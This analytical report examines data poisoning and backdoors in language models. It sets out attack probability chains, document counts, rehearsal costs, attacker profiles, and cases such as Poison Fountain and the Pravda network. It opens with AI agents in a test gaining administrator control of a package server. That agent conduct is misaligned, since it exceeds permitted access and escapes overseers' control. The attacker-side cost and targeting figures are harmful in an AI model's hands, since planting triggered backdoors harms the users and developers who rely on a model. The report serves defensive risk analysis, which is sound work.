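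OpenAI's account of the July incident gives a rare view of its internal monitoring. On 26 June, its AI agents gained administrator control of a server that supplied software packages to research machines. An alert the next day led staff to the test, but they decided not to stop it. They discovered the full compromise on 5 July, after the overloaded server had failed. Although the incident involved AI agents rather than employees, the delay suggests that a person with similar access might also have gone unnoticed for days, at least at OpenAI. The company has since announced tighter controls.

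### Signatures, provenance records and vetting

A publisher can sign a model by using a secret key to produce a code for its files. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the files come from the holder of the secret key and have not changed since they were signed. This check can detect later tampering with the files, but not a backdoor that the model learned before the publisher signed it.

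| Attack | Would a signature reveal it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone imitates a trusted publisher | Yes, if users check who signed the files | Checks on new accounts |
| An intruder changes files on a hub | Yes, unless the intruder also has the key | Downloading a fixed earlier version |
| The publisher plants a backdoor | No | Behavioural tests, limits on what the model can do |
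| A contractor poisons examples | No | Records of who wrote what, review by others |
| An insider alters a training run | No, if the company signs the result | Approval by a second person, logs the insider can't edit |

Provenance records document where the data came from, who changed it and which base model the developer used. They can't show that an example is harmless, but they help once somebody finds a problem. If a developer discovers poisoned examples from one contractor, it can find and remove that person's other work, then repeat the fine-tuning, which costs much less than repeating pretraining. Records also make a malicious contractor more likely to be caught. They are less useful to someone who downloads a model, because publishers of open-weight models often keep their training data private. Boisvert and colleagues note that even when publishers release the data, there is too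 much to inspect thoroughly.

Vetting works best against malicious code. Safetensors, a file format that stores parameters without executable code, prevents the kind of attack that pickle files allow, but it doesn't protect a user who also agrees to run a separate program from the publisher. The user can't rely on automated review of that program either. Four standard security scanners raised no alerts about Li and colleagues' malicious code, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recognise its purpose in 20 attempts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced human reviewer might notice the unusual operations.

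They recommend that users refuse by default to run a publisher's code, which would stop their attack but also rule out nearly half of the popular models they surveyed. A company could instead use a version of the code that someone it trusts has written or reviewed. It could also train with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence. In their tests, this reduced the theft of secrets to zero. They warn that the noise could prevent a base model from learning its intended task, but the preprint lacks the figures to judge how much performance would suffer.

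## Adding up the requirements of a layered attack

An attacker on the open web has to get text past moderators, crawlers and filters. The text's effect then has to survive pretraining and post-training, and a user has to activate the trigger. A contractor or dataset supplier can skip several of these steps.

### The chain as a product

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(placed) × P(included | placed) × P(learned | included) × P(kept | learned) × P(met | kept) × P(acts | met) × P(unnoticed | acts)

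The vertical bar means "given that", and each term assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, not just the one before it.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Placed: the text is online when the crawler visits | 3.4% of sampled pages have comment sections, but nobody knows how many would accept and keep a stranger's comment | Partly measured |
| Included: the text reaches the training set | About 4% of comments on such pages | Simulated on one pipeline |
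| Learned: pretraining installs the backdoor | 250 documents were enough for gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Measured for simple payloads |
| Kept: the backdoor survives post-training | About 500,000 documents were enough for a harmful command in a 4-billion-parameter agent, and 250 were not | Measured on small models |
| Met: the trigger appears in the model's input | Depends on the trigger and the victim | Guess |
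| Acts: the payload takes effect | Depends on the agent's permissions and network access | Guess |
| Unnoticed: nobody stops the attack first | No direct evidence | Guess |

The first four steps happen once for each model, while the others recur whenever someone uses it. The success rate across prompts is therefore different from the chance that an attack leaves a working backdoor. Hu and colleagues report a success rate of 92.7% for their largest agent, which is the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the planted command at least once in 32 tries. The evidence for the chance of leaving a working backdoor is three training runs, all of which produced one. If the true chance were only 37%, three successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20.

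The true probabilities may be lower than the guesses, because each term can contain several conditions. Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists five for an agent that steals data: access to a secret, the trigger, permission to act, an outgoing connection, and a recipient who can read the result. If each held 80% of the time once the earlier ones did, all five would hold only about 33% of the time. The formula puts detection last for convenience, but it could happen at several points, since someone could notice the comments, the training documents or the command.

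### A worked example

If a share p of attempts ends up in the training set, an attacker needs about n/p attempts to get n documents into it. Graf and colleagues estimated p at 0.13% for a randomly chosen page, which works out to about 4% for a page with a comment section. The table applies both figures to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study and to the roughly 500,000 documents for the 92.7% result. It also shows how many comments of about 50 tokens would contain the same amount of text.

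| Target in the training set | Randomly chosen pages | Pages with comment sections |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 8,400 comments (as much text as the 250 documents) | 6.5 million | 210,000 |
| 500,000 documents | 385 million | 12.6 million |
| 2 million comments (as much text as the 500,000 documents) | 1.5 billion | 51 million |

Automated software could easily post on 6,300 pages, but posting on 12.6 million would be much harder. Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl contains perhaps 71 million pages with comment sections, so the attacker would have to post on about 18% of them. If only 23% have forms open to anyone, the attacker would need more than three-quarters of those. Other crawls contain other pages where the attacker could post, but a campaign of that size seems very unlikely to go unnoticed.

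Even this estimate assumes that planting a command depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the training set. Hu and colleagues used 500,000 documents in 100 billion tokens. If the backdoor needs a 0.1% share, a training set as large as Olmo 3's would require about 30 million documents, or comments on about 750 million pages. That is about ten times the number of comment pages in the June crawl.

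An attacker using their own websites might need fewer pages. FineWeb's filters kept about a third of the pages that had already passed the language filter. If they kept poisoned pages at the same rate, and if Common Crawl took ten pages from each site at $15 a year per site, 250 documents would require about 75 sites and $1,100 a year. Half a million documents would require about 150,000 sites and $2.3 million a year. The figure of ten pages per site is still a guess. A network of 150,000 related sites would also be much easier to find than one of 75.

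### Why the results can't simply be multiplied

The 0.13% figure is a share of web pages and the 92.7% figure is a share of test prompts, so multiplying them does not give the odds of success.

The texts also differ in length and content. The inclusion figure comes from comments averaging 37.5 words, while the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. A blog that accepts a short question about travel may reject several pages of random characters. Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb after its developers had filtered it, so those documents were never filtered.

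The simulation by Graf and colleagues also left out moderation. The comments they replaced had already stayed up long enough for the crawler to save them, so in effect they assumed that every site would accept the planted text and leave it up. If moderators and spam filters removed nine out of ten planted comments before the crawler arrived, every figure in the table would be ten times larger.

Some results overlap and are easy to double count. The 92.7% figure already covers both learning the backdoor and keeping it through post-training. Multiplying it by a success rate from the 250-document study would count the learning step twice and combine results for different payloads.

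Matsuoka proposes a rule for such cases: evidence for every step shows that each step is feasible, but not that anyone has completed the whole sequence or that the chances stay the same when the steps are combined. None of these teams ran the single experiment that a sound estimate would need, in which researchers put harmless planted text through a full curation pipeline, pretrain a model on the output, give it realistic post-training and then test the trigger.

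### Why more pages don't buy certainty

If each comment had an independent 4% chance of inclusion, an attacker who posted 6,300 comments would have a roughly even chance of getting at least 250 into the training set. Posting about 7,000, or 11% more, would raise that chance to 95%.

The assumption is wrong because the comments share many of the same risks. A developer who strips comments from pages removes every one of them with a single rule. A developer who trains only on rewritten text removes nearly all artificial poison. Let q be the chance that the developer takes some step that removes all the poison. Then

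P(enough poison) = (1 − q) × P(enough poison | no such step)

If q is 40%, 7,000 comments give the attacker a 57% chance, and no number of comments can raise it above 60%.

Failures can also cluster by website. Pages on the same site usually have the same layout and comment software, so text extraction may keep all of the site's comments or none of them. Graf and colleagues sampled pages from across the web, whereas an attacker who posts 7,000 comments on 50 sites is making closer to 50 independent attempts than 7,000. Spreading the poison across comments, the attacker's own sites and code repositories would reduce the risk that it all fails together before training, but would cost more. It would not help with post-training, which the model goes through only once.

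The attacker also gets very little feedback. A poisoner may wait many months to learn whether an attempt worked, while someone who breaks into a computer usually learns within seconds and can try again. Olmo 3's web text, for example, ended in December 2024, and the paper describing the models appeared a year later. The attacker can then try the trigger on the released model, but if it fails, they can't tell whether a moderator, a filter or post-training was the cause.

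A failed test can also be misleading. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent that Hu and colleagues trained issued the command in about 0.07% of single tries. At that rate, an attacker would need about 1,000 tries for an even chance of seeing it once. If the model runs on the developer's servers, each try leaves the trigger in the developer's logs.

An attacker who plants text on the web also cannot choose which developer collects it. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of training a model that keeps the backdoor. If those chances were independent, there would be a 41% chance of affecting at least one model. The real figure would probably be lower, because developers share sources and use similar filters. Those odds may be enough for an attacker who wants to cause damage anywhere, but an attacker targeting one developer still has only a 10% chance, and may also backdoor a model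 that their own organisation uses.

### What a rehearsal costs

An attacker without feedback can practise on a model of their own. The computation needed to train a language model is approximately

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This gives 2.4 × 10^21 operations for Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 100 billion tokens. The team used 16 Nvidia H200 processors for 4.5 days, or 1,728 processor-hours. That implies each processor performed about 390 trillion operations per second, roughly two-fifths of its rated maximum, which is normal efficiency. Post-training took about another 100 processor-hours.

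The cloud company Nebius charges $5.40 an hour for an H200 from October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, one complete rehearsal costs about $9,900, not counting the cost of writing the poisoned documents. A rehearsal on the older H100, which does calculations about as fast but has less memory, would cost between $5,000 and $6,500, based on the hourly transaction price of $2.74 and median advertised price of $3.53 in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rehearsals have become more expensive during 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 160% rise in H200 rental prices since January.

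Many companies and some individuals could afford that. But an attacker would learn little from one rehearsal, because identical attacks can turn out very differently. The three runs with the rare trigger and the largest agent ended with success rates of 3.8% to 20.0%. Ten runs would give a better idea of the odds and would cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Rehearsing at the scale of a leading model would cost far more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens but doesn't publish the number of parameters. If such a model used 200 billion parameters for each token, which is only a guess, pretraining would take 5,000 times as much computation as the small model. At Nebius's price, that would cost about $47 million and take 10,000 processors 36 days, before any reinforcement learning. The attacker would also need a close imitation of OpenAI's private data and training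 methods.

In practice, an attacker would have to extrapolate from small models. The effect of model size depends on the payload, since larger models kept more of a planted command in one set of experiments and less of a planted brand preference in another. A successful test on a small model also wouldn't show whether the poisoned content would pass moderation, be crawled or escape detection.

### One layer or two

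An extra layer can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Hu and colleagues tested two triggers, and only the rare one requires the attacker to do anything after training. The largest agent issued the command in 50.9% of single tries with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one, though the two sets of test tasks also differed.

The gap between the two triggers can widen if an agent meets one less often than the other. An agent might perform 10,000 tasks, of which 100 contain the ordinary trigger and 10 involve a page where the attacker has placed the rare string. The attacker could then expect about 51 planted commands from the ordinary trigger and 0.18 from the rare one, so the rare trigger would probably never work. Its exact position in the input seems to matter little. It worked on 10.5% of prompts within 32 tries when it arrived in a pasted note, and on 12.5% when it was inserted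 at a random point in the request.

Fine-tuning by the victim can add another layer. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its confidential instructions, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated classification task. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The victim would have had little reason to suspect the model, since its accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model.

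The attack is less likely to work if it needs fine-tuning to switch it on. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, the planted brand appeared in 43.6% of answers after standard fine-tuning on medical questions, but the average across the eight set-ups described earlier was 13.8%. An attacker who considered all eight equally likely should therefore expect about a third of the standard result. Rehearsing this attack also takes extra compute, because the method simulates 50 steps of the victim's fine-tuning for every step of the attacker's training.

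An attacker still has reasons to accept a second layer. A rare trigger lets the attacker control when the payload appears, while a common one might activate it during the developer's tests. Matsuoka adds that planting the backdoor separately from activating it makes each event look less suspicious and allows different people to carry them out. The separation also means the attacker can lose control of the backdoor if somebody else discovers the trigger.

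Alternative routes raise an attack's chance of success, whereas extra required steps lower it. If each step or route has an independent 10% chance of success, an attack that needs two steps has a 1% chance, and an attack with two alternative routes has a 19% chance. A defender therefore gains more from a control at a step that every route shares than from one that blocks a single route. In Matsuoka's model, a reliable outside check on what an agent may do stops every route to a large-scale attack. Scanning newly released models leaves open the route through an agent's stored memory.

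### Which knowledge helps an attacker most

The experiments make it possible to compare several kinds of knowledge, although they measure different things.

| What the attacker knows | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that occurs in the victim's tasks | 1.8% of single tries | 50.9% of single tries |
| Which web pages have comment sections | 0.13% inclusion per page | About 4% inclusion per page |
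| That the victim fine-tunes with standard settings | 13.8% of answers, averaged over eight set-ups | 43.6% of answers |
| How the developer's filters respond to the text | Baseline survival | No significant improvement |
| The victim's fine-tuning dataset (medical questions) | 40.1% of answers | 2.1% of answers |

An attacker gains more from knowing what kind of work the victim does than from knowing exactly which data the victim trains on. Knowing whether a developer strips comments or rewrites its web text could matter more than anything in the table, because the attacker could then judge whether a route is worth trying, but no experiment has measured this benefit.

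Attacks are easier to rehearse when developers publish their recipes. With Olmo 3, an attacker can run the real filters on a test page, practise with the real post-training data and later search the published dataset to see which planted texts got in. That search gives the attacker some of the feedback that is missing when the developer is closed. Published intermediate versions also make practice cheaper. Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would cost just under $1 million at Nebius's price, but someone who resumes from an intermediate version, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, pays only for the remaining training.

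It is unclear how much this helps in practice, since feedback from the filters did not significantly improve the survival of planted comments. A published recipe also describes the previous model, and the next one may use different filters. Openness also helps defenders, because outside researchers can search the published data for poison and run the same rehearsals with a harmless payload for the same price.

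## Who could realistically mount such an attack

Few attackers would lack the money. The 75 websites in the earlier cost example, which might get 250 documents into a training set, would cost about $1,100 a year. Attackers differ more in how many web pages they control, what they know about the victim's training, how long they are willing to wait and what they risk if identified. The table gives rough judgements based on the experiments described so far and the cases that follow.

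| Attacker | Pages or access | Knowledge of the victim's training | Risk if identified | Most plausible attack | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A few websites and code repositories | Published recipes | Low to moderate | A simple trigger in a small developer's model | Poor, especially against a chosen model |
| Activist group | Volunteers' websites | Published recipes, perhaps a sympathetic insider | Low, and members often announce what they do | Making models less accurate in general | Poor so far |
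| Spam or search-ranking business | Thousands of pages, plus comments on other people's | How crawlers work, little about training | Loss of sites and clients | A preference for a client's brand | Fair in live search, weak in training |
| Criminal group | Stolen accounts and hacked sites | Usually little | Prosecution | A tampered model or a planted command | Possible, but malware pays sooner |
| Company | A large site that developers already trust | Good if it trains models itself | Lawsuits, lost customers | A preference for its own products | Fair in live search, uncertain in training |
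| State | Hundreds of sites, plus state media | Can hire specialists or recruit insiders | Sanctions | Slanted answers, or a planted command | Good for slant in some languages, untested for a command |
| Model publisher | Its own training run | Complete up to release, little afterwards | Loss of its reputation | A backdoor in the published model | Good if people use the model unchanged |
| Contractor | Fine-tuning examples | Moderate | Dismissal, prosecution | A backdoor with a simple payload | Fair |
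| Insider | Data, code or parameters | Very good | Dismissal, prosecution | Almost any backdoor | Good if nobody checks the insider's work |

Spam and search-ranking businesses have the most relevant experience for attacks through web content, since the attack that Graf and colleagues simulated looks much like ordinary comment spam. But these businesses' clients want results they can see. Getting a brand into chatbots' answers is now its own trade, called generative engine optimization, which Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, describes as a cousin of search engine optimization. A client can check this work by asking a chatbot. A preference planted in training, by contrast, might take a year to appear, and fine-tuning removed most of it from the largest model in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

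Criminals also tend to want quick returns, but attackers who plant a command have to wait for the poisoned model to come into use. The command has to point to a server they still control by then, and a hosting company or the police could shut it down in the meantime. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face didn't have this wait, because the model stole credentials from anyone who ran it.

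Developers have good reasons to keep a well-known company's pages in their training data, which gives the company an advantage over spammers. Companies also routinely praise their own products on their websites, so it would be hard to prove that anyone had meant to poison a model. A hidden trigger would be harder to explain as marketing, and the employees who planted it would leave records that any of them could disclose.

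These categories can overlap. A state or a criminal group could pay a contractor to gain direct access to one developer's data, instead of planting content on the open web, where the odds of success are poor.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a volunteer campaign to feed faulty text and code to AI crawlers. In January 2026, Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* reported that people who work on AI had conceived it. The Register's source, an anonymous employee of a major US technology company, said the 250-document study had inspired the project, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*.

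Participating websites serve AI crawlers material from one central feed. Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the program that generates this material, and each took effect on every participating site without any work by the owners. The campaign is therefore easy to join, but it depends heavily on one person. In the project's Reddit forum, Zhang and colleagues found that the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author and 22.9% of the comments. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5% of the forum's 306 threads, and doubts in 16.3%.

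Zhang and colleagues found only 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl, ten of code and four of text, all from the developer's own feed. They also looked up one independent site that served the material, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The true reach may be larger, because AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect.

Even with many more documents, this campaign would be unlikely to create a backdoor, because a backdoor needs many documents that pair the same cue with the same response, and the feed produces different errors for every request. The campaign could make a model slightly less accurate, which a developer has a reasonable chance of noticing in routine tests.

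Poisoning also interests few opponents of AI. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 Reddit posts that described action against AI, and only 151 (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. Artists' tools for disguising images were far more popular.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of automated news sites that mostly republish pro-Russian material. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, and investigators later counted over 3.6 million articles published in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). That is almost 10,000 a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites collect articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

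The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, inferred the network's purpose from its design. It found the sites so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were meant for machines. It calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

The network has kept publishing despite being exposed. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, according to which the German edition has published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023 and was still adding about 100 a day in June 2026. That is far below the edition's three-year average of about 730 a day.

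#### Citations in chatbot answers

Most of the evidence about the network's influence concerns what chatbots repeat or cite. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that was never in its training data, so a citation doesn't show that anyone has poisoned the model.

The results vary widely because the tests used different questions. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in early 2025, and they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise that test for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for grouping answers that repeated false claims with answers that flagged them as disinformation. In their own test that April, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34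 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim.

Newer models did much worse on questions chosen to be difficult. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers topics with little or no mainstream reporting. On contested topics, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

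Alyukov and colleagues attribute such answers to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so a chatbot uses whatever it finds. In their test, nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers about narrow claims that closely matched the network's stories. They treat this as evidence against grooming, but the two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can choose an obscure subject precisely because nobody else has written about it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some data voids may be artificial.

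Even a low rate can affect many people. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate could be far off because it multiplies survey results, search trends and other approximate figures. It also concerns users' exposure to propaganda rather than model training.

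#### Evidence about training

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, looks for the network earlier in the pipeline, in Common Crawl. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It concludes that training data has already been compromised, but also notes that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a training set.

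The Olmo 3 pipeline kept roughly 4% of English pages, and FineWeb's filters kept about a third. At those rates, 40,000 pages would leave roughly 1,600 to 13,000 documents. That is well above the 250 that installed a gibberish backdoor, but far below the 500,000 that Hu and colleagues used in their test of a planted command. Removing duplicates would probably cut the number further, since the network mostly copies other people's articles. Those articles also spread political claims to anyone who reads them, whereas a backdoor needs a trigger.

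DFRLab tested whether propaganda had entered Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, by giving it the opening lines of known articles and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its material, so the test can't determine whether Pravda's propaganda has entered AI models.

DFRLab did report results for other operations. The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. The number of archived pages is therefore a poor guide to what a model learns. The RT result strongly suggests that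 the article was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model treats the claims as true or that any phrase triggers them.

Governments can also influence training without secret websites. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in six studies that government control of the media already affects models' output through their training data. Commercial models answered the same questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. The effect may be greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. These findings are the best evidence that a state can change models through the web, but they concern a general slant that needs no trigger and that researchers can find by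 comparing languages.

#### What developers can remove

The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, removed Russian propaganda sites, including the Pravda network, from their training data, and believe they were the first to filter for this purpose. Blocking listed sites does not remove the same claims published elsewhere. For *SWARM*, by Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), trained coders checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of Russian propaganda. A block list missed most of the pages that supported it, because mainstream sites also carried such content.

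Wikipedia is another indirect route into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counts 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A developer who blocks the network's sites would still collect those pages, including any claims editors took from the network.

### A contractor's plan to "train" chatbots

Documents leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, UK and EU sanctions, describe larger plans. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that a project for Germany claimed to have created 200,000 web pages and aimed to "train" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. An outsider can't make an AI company retrain its model every month, so "train" probably means getting text into the search results that chatbots read.

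The figures come from the agency's own planning papers, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. However, the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reports in *РФ хоче запустити мережу фейкових "Вікіпедій”, маючи дві мети* that Bloomberg verified 42 of the sites and found nearly all of them at a single Russian internet address. A hosting company also suspended three imitations of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia. An operator who put so many sites at one address was evidently not trying very hard to hide the connection between them, whereas a covert backdoor campaign would have to hide it.

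### Faster attacks with the same aim

A training-time backdoor competes with methods that work sooner and give the attacker more feedback.

| Attack | Time until it works | Feedback to the attacker | How the victim can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | As soon as a model reads the text | Often immediate | Remove or filter the text |
| Manipulated search results | Under a day in one timed case | Anyone can ask the chatbot | Block the page or site |
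| Ordinary intrusion | Seconds to weeks | Usually immediate | Remove the intruder, restore the system |
| Training-time backdoor | Months to more than a year | Little, and only after release | Retrain the model, or block the payload |

A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, and within 24 hours leading chatbots were repeating it. The chatbots almost certainly found the article through live search, although Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents the case as an example of poisoned training data. Companies don't normally collect a page, retrain a model and release it within a day.

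Governments with large budgets use this faster method too. According to Politico figures cited by Novak, Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing opinion in the US, and about $1 billion worldwide. Some of that money paid for articles meant for chatbots to pick up. The sponsor can check and adjust the results, so for most purposes an attacker with the same money would have little reason to gamble on influencing a model's training.

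### When a backdoor is worth the wait

Waiting for a backdoor makes more sense if faster methods can't reach the victim. A company may run an open-weight model on its own computers, with no web access and no input from strangers. Search manipulation doesn't work there, and an attacker has no obvious way to inject a prompt. A backdoor is already inside the model, and a trigger that occurs in the company's normal work can activate it without outside input. The payload would also have to work without web access, for example by adding a flaw to the company's code.

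Blocking a website also doesn't remove a backdoor from a model already trained on it. Some backdoors fade during fine-tuning on clean data, and developers often replace their models, so DFRLab overstates the damage in calling it permanent. But a replacement may learn from the same poisoned pages, because archived copies remain available.

Actors who already publish on a large scale for other reasons risk less by attempting an attack. A state that produces millions of propaganda articles can poison some of them with little extra effort. It doesn't need to know when the next model will be trained, because it can keep publishing until a model trains on enough of the poisoned articles. But developers are more likely to exclude a network that researchers have already exposed.

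Some attackers might wait a very long time for a very large reward. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers someone who secretly makes advanced AI systems loyal to them and later uses those systems to seize power. Forethought calls the piece a rough note and expresses limited confidence in its conclusions. A loyalty that guides behaviour in many situations would probably be much harder to teach than one fixed command, so an insider seems a more plausible attacker than an outsider who controls websites.

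Small specialist models may also be more valuable targets than famous chatbots. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial systems are much harder to poison than a Wikipedia paragraph, and that hospitals, banks and government agencies often use models with narrower data and fewer checks. The article doesn't test this argument, but the argument fits the evidence on fine-tuning, where a supplier can place a few hundred examples directly in a dataset.

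### How much work AI models save

At the journalist's pace of 20 minutes per article, one person could write 250 documents in about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. Writing 500,000 would take about 83 years of full-time work. AI therefore makes little difference to the smallest attacks but makes the largest ones possible for a small team. Hu and colleagues used documents much shorter than a normal article, so the estimate of 83 years may be several times too high, but the conclusion would be the same.

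State-backed campaigns already use this labour. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israeli-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays so that chatbots will pick them up. The EU's diplomatic service found AI in 27% of the cases of foreign information manipulation it recorded in 2025, an increase of 259% in a year, according to Centrum.cz. Developers' safeguards only partly limit such use. InfoOps Bench, published in July 2026, tested 17 models and found that some carried out manipulative requests and even added invented details, according to PSM's Ukrainian-language article *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*.

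Running the sites was already fairly cheap. The Pravda network has long used automation to republish articles, and one content management system can serve dozens of sites. An AI agent could take over more of the maintenance, but it can't make established sites link to new ones, prevent a host from closing an account or shorten the wait for a new model. It also doesn't help an attacker predict post-training. These obstacles now matter more than producing the text, except perhaps for attackers working in a language that AI models handle badly.

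### Official warnings and sceptical views

Official bodies treat poisoning as a risk organisations should prepare for. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued guidance on AI data security in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it covers checking where data comes from during collection and controlling its quality. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for secure and resilient AI in national security uses. NIST's taxonomy lists control over training data as one of the capabilities an attacker may have.

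Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped run the 250-document study. ExecutiveGov has repeated the popular misreading of that study to defence readers, telling them that attackers need only post 250 poisoned documents online to backdoor a model of any size.

Ukraine's digital ministry describes a broader threat. According to PSM, the ministry warns that attackers mass-produce false material for the sources chatbots use, and that a forged file in a company's internal documents could mislead the company's own AI system. The ministry's proposed remedies include a Ukrainian language model trained on verified data.

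Alyukov and colleagues worry more about overreaction. They argue that false claims reach a user only when the question is very specific, the topic is poorly covered and the chatbot's safeguards fail, and that alarm about foreign manipulation can reduce trust in reliable news. They would rather support good journalism on neglected subjects. The results from GDI suggest that such questions can still cause serious problems for newer models. But neither study tested for backdoors, so neither the sceptics' case against grooming nor the evidence of propaganda in chatbots' answers shows how likely a backdoor is.

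### The record of confirmed cases

To confirm that web data had backdoored a production model, investigators would have to find the poisoned documents in its training data, show that the model reacts to their trigger and rule out other causes. Poison Fountain and the Pravda network have both placed text in Common Crawl, but the published studies do not connect either to a trigger in a deployed model. The RT article that Llama reproduced shows that propaganda can enter a major model, but it involved no trigger.

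Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that none of the analyst or survey sources the security company checked gives a figure for how often poisoning occurs. The lack of figures doesn't mean poisoning is rare, because outsiders can't search the private training data of leading developers and might never find a backdoor with an unusual trigger unless they know the phrase. An attacker who has waited a year for a backdoor to work also has a strong reason to keep it secret.

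The lack of a known case is more reassuring about some backdoors than others. If a common phrase made a popular chatbot write gibberish, users would probably report it within days. They would be much less likely to notice a rare trigger that makes a coding agent add one small flaw.
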